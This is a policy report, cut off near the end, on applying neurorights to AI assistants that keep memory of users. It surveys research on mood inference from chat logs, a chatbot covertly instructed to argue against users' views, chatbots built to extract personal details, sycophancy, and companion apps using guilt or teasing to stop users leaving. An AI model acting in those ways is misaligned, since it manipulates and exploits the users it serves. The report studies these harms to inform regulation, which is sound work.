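# Mental Privacy and Cognitive Liberty Rules for AI Assistants

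## The rights proposed for neurotechnology and the AI assistants they might cover

Neurorights are a family of rights that scholars have proposed to protect the brain and mind from technology, either as additions to human rights law or as new readings of existing rights. Most of the proposals date from 2017 or later and were written with devices in mind, such as scanners and headsets that record brain activity, or implants and coils that stimulate it. AI assistants have since come into daily use. These are conversational AI systems that keep information about their users over time and can read users' files or act on their behalf. They do not record or stimulate brain activity, but they may hold records of a user's worries and plans going back years, and their software can infer the user's mood or intentions from them. People writing rules for AI assistants will encounter neurorights terms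 early and will need to know what those terms were meant to cover.

### Why brain devices prompted talk of new rights

For most of history people could learn about another person's mental life only from what that person said and did. The bioethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno argued in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017) that this was ending. In one experiment they cited, volunteers silently decided whether to add or subtract two numbers, and researchers could tell from brain activity which they intended 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another, a computer identified 45 volunteers with 94% accuracy from their brains' responses to a list of acronyms. Companies were already selling headsets that read brainwaves for games and meditation. Other devices change brain activity. In one study of deep brain stimulation,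 which uses surgically implanted electrodes, more than half of the patients described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves afterwards.

The legal argument is that privacy law assumes people can filter what they reveal, and protects their decisions about whom to tell. People cannot filter a brain recording this way, because it picks up signals they neither control nor notice. The information also cannot be neatly separated from the brain activity that produces it, a difficulty that Ienca and Andorno call the "inception problem". Protection would therefore have to begin earlier, with the neural activity itself.

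Ienca and Andorno conceded that interrogators, polygraph examiners and hypnotists were probing people's minds long before brain scanners existed. They gave these methods less weight because the methods rely on proxies such as speech, behaviour and pulse, and because they work badly. This 2017 distinction is one of degree. AI assistants also rely on proxies, mainly speech, so the case for limiting the proposed rights to neurotechnology is only as strong as the claim that inference from speech is poor.

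### The four rights of 2017

Cognitive liberty is the oldest of the four. Ienca, in *On Neurorights* (2021), traces it to the early 2000s, when the neuroethicist Wrye Sententia defined it as a right to control one's own consciousness and "electrochemical thought process". The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz later divided it into a freedom to use technologies that alter one's mind and a freedom to refuse them. Ienca and Andorno took up only the freedom to refuse, so in their paper the right means that nobody may force a neurodevice on anyone. An employer who makes drivers wear a headset that monitors their brainwaves would breach it. A comparable case for assistants is an employer who makes staff do all their correspondence through an assistant that keeps notes on them. A rule that stops adults from using an assistant they want restricts the freedom to use, which Ienca and Andorno left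 aside.

Ienca and Andorno's 2017 version of mental privacy protects brain information, including information that the person does not consciously control, against illegitimate access and against leaking into wider circulation. Their example is a consumer headset that sends its readings to an app and then to cloud storage, where a third party can open them without going near the wearer. An operator (the company that makes an assistant available) stores chats in much the same way, but the user typed them. Ienca and Andorno wanted to protect information before a person expresses it in speech or print, and a typed confession has already been expressed. From many typed messages, however, software can draw a conclusion that the user never expressed and perhaps never consciously reached. Ienca and Andorno wanted a new right because people cannot filter what they do not know they are giving away.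 That reason applies well to such conclusions, but their definition does not cover them.

The definition of mental integrity is stricter still. An act threatens it only if the act directly accesses and manipulates neural signalling, lacks the person's informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. A hacker who takes over a patient's implanted stimulator and impairs the patient's movement meets all three conditions. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is a long series of conversations that feeds a user's despair or delusions. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, counted more than a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and the companion service Character.AI over serious and sometimes fatal harms. Even if the plaintiffs prove every fact, the 2017 definition excludes these cases because no one directly manipulated a neural signal. Later usage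 is looser. *Consent in flux*, an article on brain implants and informed consent, treats any alteration of mental states without consent as a breach of mental integrity, which an assistant could commit.

Psychological continuity protects the coherence of a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices against changes that others make without consent. Unlike mental integrity, it can be violated without harm. One patient said after deep brain stimulation, "I feel like a robot". Ienca and Andorno also applied the right beyond neural devices, to advertisers who flash images on a screen for less than 30 milliseconds, too briefly for conscious notice, to make people prefer one product to another. An AI assistant could raise the same concern if it drafted someone's messages and chose their reading for years while gradually moving their tastes towards whatever its operator sells. *Consent in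 flux* cites an argument by Cassinadri and Ienca that removing a brain implant against the wearer's will also breaches psychological continuity, because the implant has become part of how the wearer thinks. A user whose AI companion disappears overnight could try a similar argument.

Ienca and Andorno did not present mental privacy, mental integrity or psychological continuity as absolute. They saw a plausible case for compulsory brain scans of suspects in serious crimes, under a court warrant, and left the limits to public debate.

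### Yuste's list and Farahany's cognitive liberty

In the same year, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering wrote on behalf of a second group, about two dozen scientists, ethicists and engineers who had met at Columbia University. In *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, Yuste, Goering and Agüera y Arcas (2017) named four concerns that they said also apply to AI: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation (using technology to enhance mental or physical abilities), and bias. They also pointed out a gap in any rule that covers only neural data. If enough volunteers share brain recordings, a company could combine these with ordinary data such as internet searches and reach "good enough" conclusions about people who declined to share anything.

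The concerns later became a list of five rights, which *It's Time for Neuro-Rights*, by Yuste, Genser and Herrmann, gives as identity, agency, mental privacy, fair access to mental augmentation, and protection from algorithmic bias. The last two have no equivalent among Ienca and Andorno's four, and protection from bias is the one most likely to matter when an employer sorts staff by what software has inferred about them. Yuste, Genser and Herrmann called for new human rights, but the Neurorights Foundation, which now promotes the same five, states that they are not new and can rest on existing treaties. The reversal reflects a long-running dispute over whether the law needs any additions.

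Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, calls the whole project cognitive liberty. *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI* (Farahany, 2023) defines it as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, including a right to use technologies that change the brain and a right against interference with mental privacy and freedom of thought. In Nautilus' *Will Neurotech Force Us to Update Human Rights?* (2022), Farahany explained that the law would establish cognitive liberty by updating the existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. Individuals would hold the right by default, and an employer could monitor fatigue only under a legal exception. This account does not depend on a sensor, and by 2023 Farahany was applying it to GPT-4, a language model, and calling for rights against mental manipulation by such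 systems.

"Cognitive liberty" can mean a right to refuse a neurotechnology headset or a broad set of rights protecting the mind. If a statute uses the term without defining it, a judge has to choose the meaning.

### The older freedom of thought

All of these proposals rely on the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion in Article 18 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The article distinguishes holding thoughts and beliefs from manifesting religion or belief in worship, practice or teaching. States may restrict manifestation on listed grounds such as public safety, but the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993) allows no limits on holding thoughts and beliefs. This protection applies even in a public emergency, and nobody may compel a person to reveal their thoughts, according to *International Human Rights Standards*, a compilation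 by USCIRF, a US government commission on religious freedom.

The practical scope of the right to freedom of thought is much less settled. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, made the first full attempt within the UN to define it. In *Freedom of thought*, Shaheed (2021) proposed four attributes: people need not disclose their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may impermissibly alter their thoughts, and the state should maintain conditions in which people can think freely. The first overlaps with mental privacy, and the third with mental integrity and psychological continuity. Shaheed found that, with one possible exception, the Human Rights Committee had never considered the right when claimants invoked it and had decided their cases on other grounds.

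International law does not define "thought", and Shaheed reports two disagreements about its meaning that matter for AI assistants. The first is over whether thought includes emotions and preferences. Farahany would exclude them and keep the word for mental products with substantive content, while others reply that emotions are part of thinking. On Farahany's view, a guess about someone's mood might not concern a thought. The second disagreement is over whether thought includes material outside the mind. Some contributors to Shaheed's report would count diaries, search histories and the contents of a smartphone. An assistant's record of its user would probably count too, but freedom of thought is protected absolutely, so no court could then order the record's release. Shaheed recognised that protecting such material absolutely would create difficulties for the justice system, and noted that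 it already has qualified protection under the right to privacy.

### What makes an assistant deeply embedded

Radsch quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing the goal of an assistant that records "every conversation you've ever had in your life", along with every book and email. Current products do less, but four features already bring some of them close to a user's inner life.

The most important is persistent memory, an assistant's use in a later conversation of information or conclusions drawn from earlier ones. The language model behind an assistant does not normally change when someone talks to it. It produces each reply from fixed parameters and from the text it receives at that moment, which engineers call the context. Memory is something the operator builds around the model, and a typical design works in four steps:

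1. The operator's servers store the transcript of each chat.
2. A model processes the transcripts and writes short notes or a running summary. The notes might record that the user has two children, is changing jobs and sleeps badly.
3. When a new conversation begins, software fetches the summary and searches the old notes and chats for passages related to the new message. The search usually compares meanings, so a question about tiredness can bring up an old chat about insomnia.
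4. The software puts this text into the context together with the user's message, and the model answers with all of it in view.

The transcript and the note are separate records, which matters for drafting a rule because deleting a chat may leave the software's note about it in place. A note can also contain a conclusion that the user never stated, and a wrong note will affect every later conversation until someone removes it.

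An assistant with access to a user's mail and files has more material to draw on, including what other people wrote to the user, and none of them agreed to that. Constant availability also changes what people tell it, since someone awake at three in the morning can type things they would not phone a friend to say. An assistant that can send messages, book appointments or buy things can act on a conclusion before any person has read it.

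An AI companion is a conversational AI system that sustains a human-like relationship with its user. Statutes also call it a "companion chatbot". People use an assistant to get something done and a companion for company, though one product can serve both purposes. In October 2025 Altman said ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, had more than 800 million weekly users, a count that includes people who have memory switched off. A survey published in 2025 by the non-profit Common Sense Media found that 72% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly.

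### One case in three versions

Suppose an adult has used an assistant for eighteen months, during which it has had access to their mail and kept notes on their conversations. The user has never mentioned depression, and no clinician has diagnosed it. The assistant has recorded in its memory, rightly or wrongly, that the user is probably depressed, based on shorter replies, cancelled plans and messages sent late at night.

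- In version A the assistant only adapts its tone. Its replies become gentler and shorter, and nobody else learns of the note.
- In version B the user's employer openly receives the conclusion and uses it in promotion decisions. The user knows this is happening.
- In version C the operator secretly times its appeals to buy a subscription to the moments when the user's mood seems lowest. The note never leaves the company.

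Under the strict 2017 definitions, none of the three versions breaches any of Ienca and Andorno's four rights, because no device has recorded or stimulated a brain. If the definitions did not require such a device, version B would engage mental privacy, and also cognitive liberty if the employee cannot refuse the assistant. Version C resembles the subliminal advertising that Ienca and Andorno placed under psychological continuity. Version A is harder to judge, because the only possible wrong is the inference itself, and many users would welcome the gentler tone.

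A draft rule that handles one version well may fail on another. A ban on secret manipulation would not stop version B, where everything is in the open, and a ban on disclosure to third parties would not stop version C. A ban on inferring mental states at all would stop both, but it would also stop version A.

### The decisions a drafter must take

An early choice limits the later ones. For instance, a drafter who decides that the harm is disclosure has little reason to regulate version A.

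1. What is the harm? The answer depends on how much an assistant can really learn about a mind and how far it can change one.
2. Do neurotechnology laws already cover it? Some states have enacted neurorights or neural data rules, and UNESCO has adopted a Recommendation on neurotechnology.
3. Should the protection take the form of a new right, or of a new application of existing law?
4. Which systems does the rule cover? The drafter has to choose a trigger, the fact that brings a system under the rule: the source of the data, the inference made, or the use to which someone puts it.
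5. What may an assistant remember and infer, and to whom may the operator pass it?
6. When may courts, police and employers obtain the records?
7. Which kinds of influence does the rule forbid, and what does it do about emotional dependence?
8. What does the operator owe users when it changes, withdraws or sells the assistant?
9. Who enforces the rule, and how can anyone check from outside that an operator complies?

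## What an assistant can learn about a mind and how far it can change one

The depression note in the example could be right or wrong, and a rule has to work in both cases. Researchers have tested, mostly since 2025, how often such notes are right and how much an operator could do with a correct one. Most of their experiments lasted minutes or days, and the longest lasted about twelve weeks, but someone may use the same assistant for years.

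### Traits and moods from chat logs

Researchers were inferring personality from people's online writing before assistants had memory. Horiuchi's *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) describes a useful baseline study, in which Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's Big Five traits (broad personality dimensions such as extraversion) from their archived Facebook posts. The estimates correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at .29 on average, and at between .22 and .33 for single traits. A correlation of .29 means that the two measures share about 8% of their variation. An employer who ranked applicants this way would do better than chance overall but would still misjudge many of them.

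Conversation has not proved reliably better than Facebook posts for inferring personality. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites two earlier projects that did fairly well. Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke used more than three million job interview transcripts, and their model's scores correlated with personality traits at .37 on average. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulated version of each person, which reproduced that person's answers with 85% accuracy. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) found weaker results when it tested three models on 555 interviews. The best model's ratings of whether people tend to find fault with others correlated with their own ratings at .17, and no model's ratings of whether people are outgoing had a correlation above zero. One explanation is that people seldom display such traits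 unless someone prompts them. Park's participants were telling an interviewer about themselves, while most of what people type to an assistant is about something else.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also reported their age, gender and country. They had a language model remove every message in which it found a user stating their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages. The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which counts both people wrongly placed in a group and people wrongly left out of it, and reaches 1 only if every guess is right. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always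 guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model got a user's gender or country right, it usually needed no more than the first tenth of their history.

Country was probably the easiest of the three to infer, since writing in Portuguese suggests that a user is Brazilian. The model treated technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in another country, often the United States or Britain, and did not correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Software could therefore still profile people after their statements about themselves were removed from the log, but the profiles were least accurate for people who did not fit its stereotypes.

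The study also tested traits closer to mental states than age and country are. In a subgroup of 212 Indian users, the model guessed religion from ChatGPT logs with a score of 0.71 and vote in the 2024 general election with a score of 0.52. These users had also donated their search histories, and the model guessed religion better (0.83) and voting worse (0.43) from their YouTube searches. Chat logs were comparable to search histories for profiling people, at least for this model and these traits, and no single source was best for every trait.

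*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of the depression note. The researchers collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people in the US, Britain and Canada, who also filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-question measure of depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks. Of these, 195 scored 10 or more, the threshold for moderate symptoms. As a group, they held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for everyone else. They also used "I" and "me" more, and sought support in 11.3% of the conversations that the researchers checked for it, compared with 5.3% for everyone else.

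These differences are real but helped very little in judging any one person. The best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.591, meaning that a randomly chosen person with symptoms would score higher than a randomly chosen person without them about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At its default setting, the classifier caught 48.7% of the people with symptoms, and 34.1% of the people it flagged had them. About 25% of the whole sample had symptoms, so a flag raised the estimated chance from about one in four to about one in three. Sehgal and colleagues considered this too weak to justify silently screening people from their private histories. They also pointed out that insomnia, shift work or caring for a relative could explain late-night use, which makes the late messages in the example poor evidence for the note.

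A current model would very plausibly beat 0.591, but it is unclear by how much. Sehgal and colleagues used a simple statistical classifier that worked from features such as counts of word types. They did not have a strong language model read each history from beginning to end and give a verdict, which is closer to what an assistant with persistent memory could do. The questionnaire also covered only two weeks, while many of the histories went back months.

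### Why most of the flagged users may not be depressed

Suppose an operator has a far better classifier than the one Sehgal and colleagues built. It correctly classifies 80% of people with depression and 80% of people without it. The operator runs it on 1,000 users, 100 of whom are depressed.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
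| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged people, or 31%, are depressed. The other 180 come from the much larger group of people who are well, because a 20% error rate on 900 people produces more wrong flags than an 80% success rate on 100 people produces right ones. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of people who have the condition, s is the share of them the classifier catches, and f is the share of everyone else it flags by mistake. If p stays at 10% and s at 80%, f has to fall from 20% to below 9% before a flag is more likely to be right than wrong.

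The classifier that Sehgal and colleagues tested was much worse than that. Its published figures imply that it flagged about 32% of the people without symptoms. Of the 1,000 users above, it would flag about 340, and about 49 of those, or one in seven, would be depressed.

The share of flags that are correct depends as much on the group being screened as on the classifier. At a clinic where half of the patients who come in about low mood turn out to be depressed, 80% of the 80% classifier's flags would be right. A vendor could honestly quote that figure to an employer whose staff are mostly well and still badly mislead the employer. Overall accuracy is no better as a guide, because a program that never flagged anybody would classify 90% of these 1,000 users correctly while missing everyone who was depressed.

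Depression at least has a diagnosis to check a guess against, but often nobody can check a guess about mood. Inoshita (2026) argues in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that software's confidence should not settle the matter. People disagree when they label the emotion in the same text, and adding more labelers removes only some of the disagreement. Researchers usually have too few labels per text to estimate how much would remain. In Inoshita's view, a model's high confidence that a message is sad is therefore no evidence that it has recovered what the emotion meant. Inoshita adds the moral premise that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it cannot recover, and concludes that the person who has the emotion should have the final say about what it means.

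The argument works well against an operator who offers a confidence score as proof, but it is weaker as a case for always believing the user. Inoshita defines an emotion's meaning as the spread of labels other people would give it, and how strangers would label a message is different from how its writer felt. People can also be wrong about their own moods. Inoshita allows that a system may have some limited authority where the labellers nearly all agree.

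### Chatbots that ask

Users disclose some personal information directly, so an operator does not have to infer it. Zaman and Garimella classified 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in their full collection as containing personal information. About one in nine of those messages concerned the user's mental state, personality or mood. Half of the users had disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

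Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested whether chatbots instructed to collect personal information get more of it from users. They had 502 people each chat with one of twelve chatbots built from three open models. Some of the chatbots behaved normally. Others tried to get personal details by asking bluntly, by helping with the user's request before asking, or by offering sympathy and relatable stories along the way.

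All three approaches collected more information from people than the normal chatbots did. The blunt and helpful chatbots collected the most, but people found them intrusive and often lied to them. Of the 40 participants the researchers confirmed had given false details, 33 had talked to a blunt or helpful chatbot. The sympathetic chatbots collected less than those two, but people found them about as trustworthy as the normal ones and were no more likely to report giving them fake information. The paper's abstract calls the sympathetic approach the most effective, which is true only if effectiveness includes causing little suspicion. For a rule on assistants, the sympathetic approach is more worrying because users are unlikely to complain about a conversation that felt kind.

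Zhan and colleagues also tried a plain form that offered a more personalised chat in exchange for personal details. Only 24% of people gave it any, while more than 90% gave some to the chatbots that were told to ask for them. Participants had a single chat with a chatbot they had no reason to use again, and the details they gave most often were age, hobbies and country. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what people confide to an assistant they have used for a year.

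People might disclose even more to a chatbot that remembers them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, tested this with 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot kept nothing from day to day. For another, it received a running summary of earlier conversations, much like the memory design in commercial assistants. For the rest, it received a profile that the researchers had made from a questionnaire.

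People in all three groups reported feeling closer to the chatbot and having more intimate conversations with it as the days went by. Memory made no difference to either. The researchers also counted disclosures in the messages, which rose somewhat faster in the memory group, whose members averaged 3.3 per session, compared with 3.0 for people whose chatbot had no memory. The difference in averages just missed statistical significance, and participants did not seem to notice it, since they reported sharing the same amount in every group.

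If that pattern holds for longer than five days, restricting memory would do little to stop people growing attached to a chatbot, because repeated use causes the attachment. Five days is very short, though. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from participants spending a week thinking about their relationships and answering survey questions about them.

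### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

AI is now more persuasive in text conversations than expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human who was trying to change their mind. They weren't told which. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them another 4.6. Professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points, and the AI moved them another 5.9.

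In the last experiment, canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising funds for Save the Children competed with an AI to persuade people to give the charity part of a real £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered almost at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained for eight hours against the AI that had beaten them. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up.

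None of this required any knowledge of the other person's mind. The AI used the same strategy on every stranger it argued with, so a rule that only restricted mental-state inference would not cover this kind of influence. Researchers disagree about how much personal knowledge would add. Akbulut and colleagues cite both Matz and colleagues, who found that messages written to fit a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive, and an earlier study by Hackenburg's group, which found that tailoring political arguments to people's demographics and starting views made only a small difference.

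The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The fundraising chat had no detectable effect on how much people gave when they received a new bonus about four and a half months later. Talking to the same assistant every day might renew the effect, but the experiments did not test that.

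Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a setting closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice features, and 3,160 registered American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their own view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the ordinary version throughout and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

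The researchers asked everyone about a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a fuller three-question index, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), which just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test. The open conversation's effect was 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as large.

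Covert persuasion failed mainly because the subject hardly ever came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. The mentions were also brief, and participants who were likely to see more of them were no more persuaded. On average, the covert group rated the service as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

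The 1-point covert effect and the 21-point open effect are hard to compare because the researchers measured them after different delays. They measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, and results from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that most of such an effect disappears within months. Many people in the covert group had last encountered the argument days or weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to make the argument in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still under a third of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this larger effect as causal, because how people used the chatbot determined who was in that group.

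The choice of subject matters more for anyone writing a rule. Few people talk to an assistant about basic income, but they constantly talk to it about what to buy, whom they have quarrelled with and whether they are any good at their job. An operator that wanted to influence those decisions would rarely have to wait for them to come up. In version C of the example, the operator doesn't wait, and makes its own appeal to buy a subscription. Velez and colleagues ran one smaller test on a subject that was certain to come up. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly took a more positive view of it with half of them. Attitudes in that half moved by 0.168 standard deviations, which is modest but several times the basic income effect, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later.

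Velez and colleagues list other limits of the main trial. Participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The hidden instruction was deliberately mild, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it. On the other hand, opinions about basic income are fairly easy to shift, and the researchers expect smaller effects on issues where people have already taken sides. The results are good evidence that a quiet change to a chatbot's instructions will not swing an election by much, but weak evidence about money, friendships or a user's opinion of themselves.

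### Agreeing, holding on and going along with delusions

An assistant can also change people by agreeing with them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. It comes partly from training, because people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer flattering ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on companion chatbots, summarises a study of sycophancy by Stanford computer scientists. In the study, AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel or to repair it, and more certain that they had been right. They also trusted the model more and wanted to use it again, which gives operators a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

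The 49% is a relative figure and does not measure how often either the models or the people approved of bad behaviour. The effects of a single conversation may also differ from those of a year of agreement, and they may spread beyond one quarrel. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice lowered people's satisfaction with human company. In their own five-day trial, people ended up less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice if their chatbot had no memory or ordinary memory, but not if it worked from a questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that a chatbot that draws on a file of facts feels more like a machine, and so does not replace a friend as easily. That is speculation, but it is worth testing for anyone who wants to limit dependence on assistants.

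In the ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues studied, people with depressive symptoms confided more than other users and asked for support about twice as often. ChatGPT pointed them towards professional help only slightly more often, in 16.9% of health-related conversations against 16.0% for other users. Its uncritical agreement also looked higher with them at first, but the difference did not hold up once the researchers allowed for the subject of the conversation, the model and other factors.

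The worst outcomes are the hardest to measure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of 19 people, most of whom came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. In one log, the user dies by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed events in the logs. Such logs can show how a conversation goes wrong over weeks, but not how often this happens, because the researchers looked only at people who reported harm. They also cannot establish what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

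*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. In an audit of six popular apps, GPT-4o played a user for four exchanges and then said farewell, 200 times on each app. Flourish, a wellness app, never tried to hold the user back. The other five did so in 37.4% of 1,000 replies, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies said it was too soon to go, others hinted at a secret or a selfie, and others suggested that the companion would suffer. The audit cannot show whether the companies designed this behaviour or the models picked it up from fiction and role-play.

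De Freitas and colleagues tested whether an AI companion's reply to a goodbye can keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who got a guilt appeal, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", stayed 42 seconds.

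Curiosity explained who stayed after the teasing reply, and anger explained why people sent more messages after the others, often to tell the companion off. Participants' ratings of guilt and enjoyment did not explain who stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. A later experiment found that the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app.

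Companion apps do use guilt, but this experiment does not show that guilt works. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this result, because guilt usually depends on a close relationship and their participants had known the companion for 15 minutes. The effect of a guilt-inducing reply is untested on the users a drafter of rules would worry about most, those who have had a companion for a year and feel responsible for it.

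### Two routes to harm

According to Horiuchi, inferring a person's mental state can hurt them if someone acts on a wrong inference or exploits a correct one. The evidence bears on these two harms differently.

A wrong inference does damage as soon as anyone with power over the user believes it. Of the 260 people whom the 80% classifier flags, 180 are not depressed, and any of them could lose a promotion over it without ever learning why. If the errors that Zaman and Garimella found are typical, a model that classes engineers as men and young people as up to date will misread some groups far more than others. The assistant can also act on its own mistake. If the note in version A is wrong, the user gets softened and shortened answers for months because of an illness they do not have. The evidence for this route to harm is strong, since the available classifiers are inaccurate enough to cause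 it.

To exploit an inference, the operator has to be right about the user and able to influence them. The experiments on influence show that conversation can influence people, at least for a while, and that a well-timed sentence can delay their leaving. None of the studies combined the two by inferring a user's state of mind and then using it against them over weeks or months, so Version C is plausible but undemonstrated. It does not need a very good classifier, though. A salesperson who sends a cheap offer to 260 people because 80 of them are depressed reaches depressed people at three times the rate of one who picks customers at random, and the 180 offers sent to people who are not depressed cost almost nothing. A classifier far too inaccurate to use fairly on employees can therefore still be useful to a marketer.

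Better technology reduces wrong inferences but makes exploitation easier. Requiring more accurate inferences, as a drafter who hears about the 180 mistakes may want to do, would also help an operator find the right users at their lowest moments. Wrong inferences require ways to check and correct what the software has concluded, while exploitation requires limits on what anyone may do with a conclusion, even a correct one. Horiuchi therefore assesses two sets of duties separately, one for weak evidence and one for intrusion and power, and lets both apply to the same case. Both could be needed for the employer in version B, who is using an illness against someone if the note is right and punishing them for an illness they never had if it is wrong.

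## Whether neurotechnology laws already cover AI assistants

Chile added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021. Since 2024, six US states have passed laws on neural data, which is information obtained by measuring nervous system activity. The assistant in the example only handles text, so its note that the user is probably depressed falls outside the neural definitions, though other law may still apply. Most of these states added neural data to a general privacy act, and in Colorado, Connecticut and Delaware, other parts of the state's privacy law cover conclusions about a person's mental health, whatever data a company drew them from.

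### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv headset

Chile's Law 21.383 amended Article 19(1) of the constitution, which protects life and physical and psychological integrity. According to Horiuchi, the amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect that integrity. It also directs lawmakers to take special care to protect brain activity and information from it when they regulate the use of technology on people.

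The amendment's wording about the brain fits AI assistants poorly. A lawyer could argue that it covers everything people type because typing comes from brain activity, but a court that accepted this argument would struggle to find anything the clause left out. The wording about integrity is more promising because it applies to technology in general. If an AI companion had encouraged someone's delusions for months, that person could argue that the technology had damaged their psychological integrity. However, the amendment contains no detailed duties, so a court would have to decide what the operator should have done.

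Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed it, had bought an Insight headset from the company Emotiv. The headset records brainwaves through electrodes on the scalp, and Emotiv stored the recordings on its cloud servers. Girardi had not paid for the full licence and could not export the recordings. The court found that Emotiv had breached the constitutional guarantees of psychological integrity and privacy. It ordered the company to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

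Emotiv argued that it used anonymised data for research and that customers had accepted its terms. The court answered that accepting terms as a customer does not mean agreeing to take part in research. This reasoning would apply easily to an assistant, since a user who wants help with email has not obviously agreed to let the operator study their moods. The ruling is still weak authority on chatbots because it concerned recordings of brain activity and Chilean judgments bind only the parties. According to heise online's *Consumer protection*, the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul has a law similar to Chile's.

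### Colorado and the limit to identification

In April 2024 Colorado became the first US state to protect neural data by statute. The findings in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) resemble Ienca and Andorno's argument that people cannot filter what a brain recording reveals. The same reasoning applies to an assistant's conclusions about a user, but the legislators based the bill's definitions on devices.

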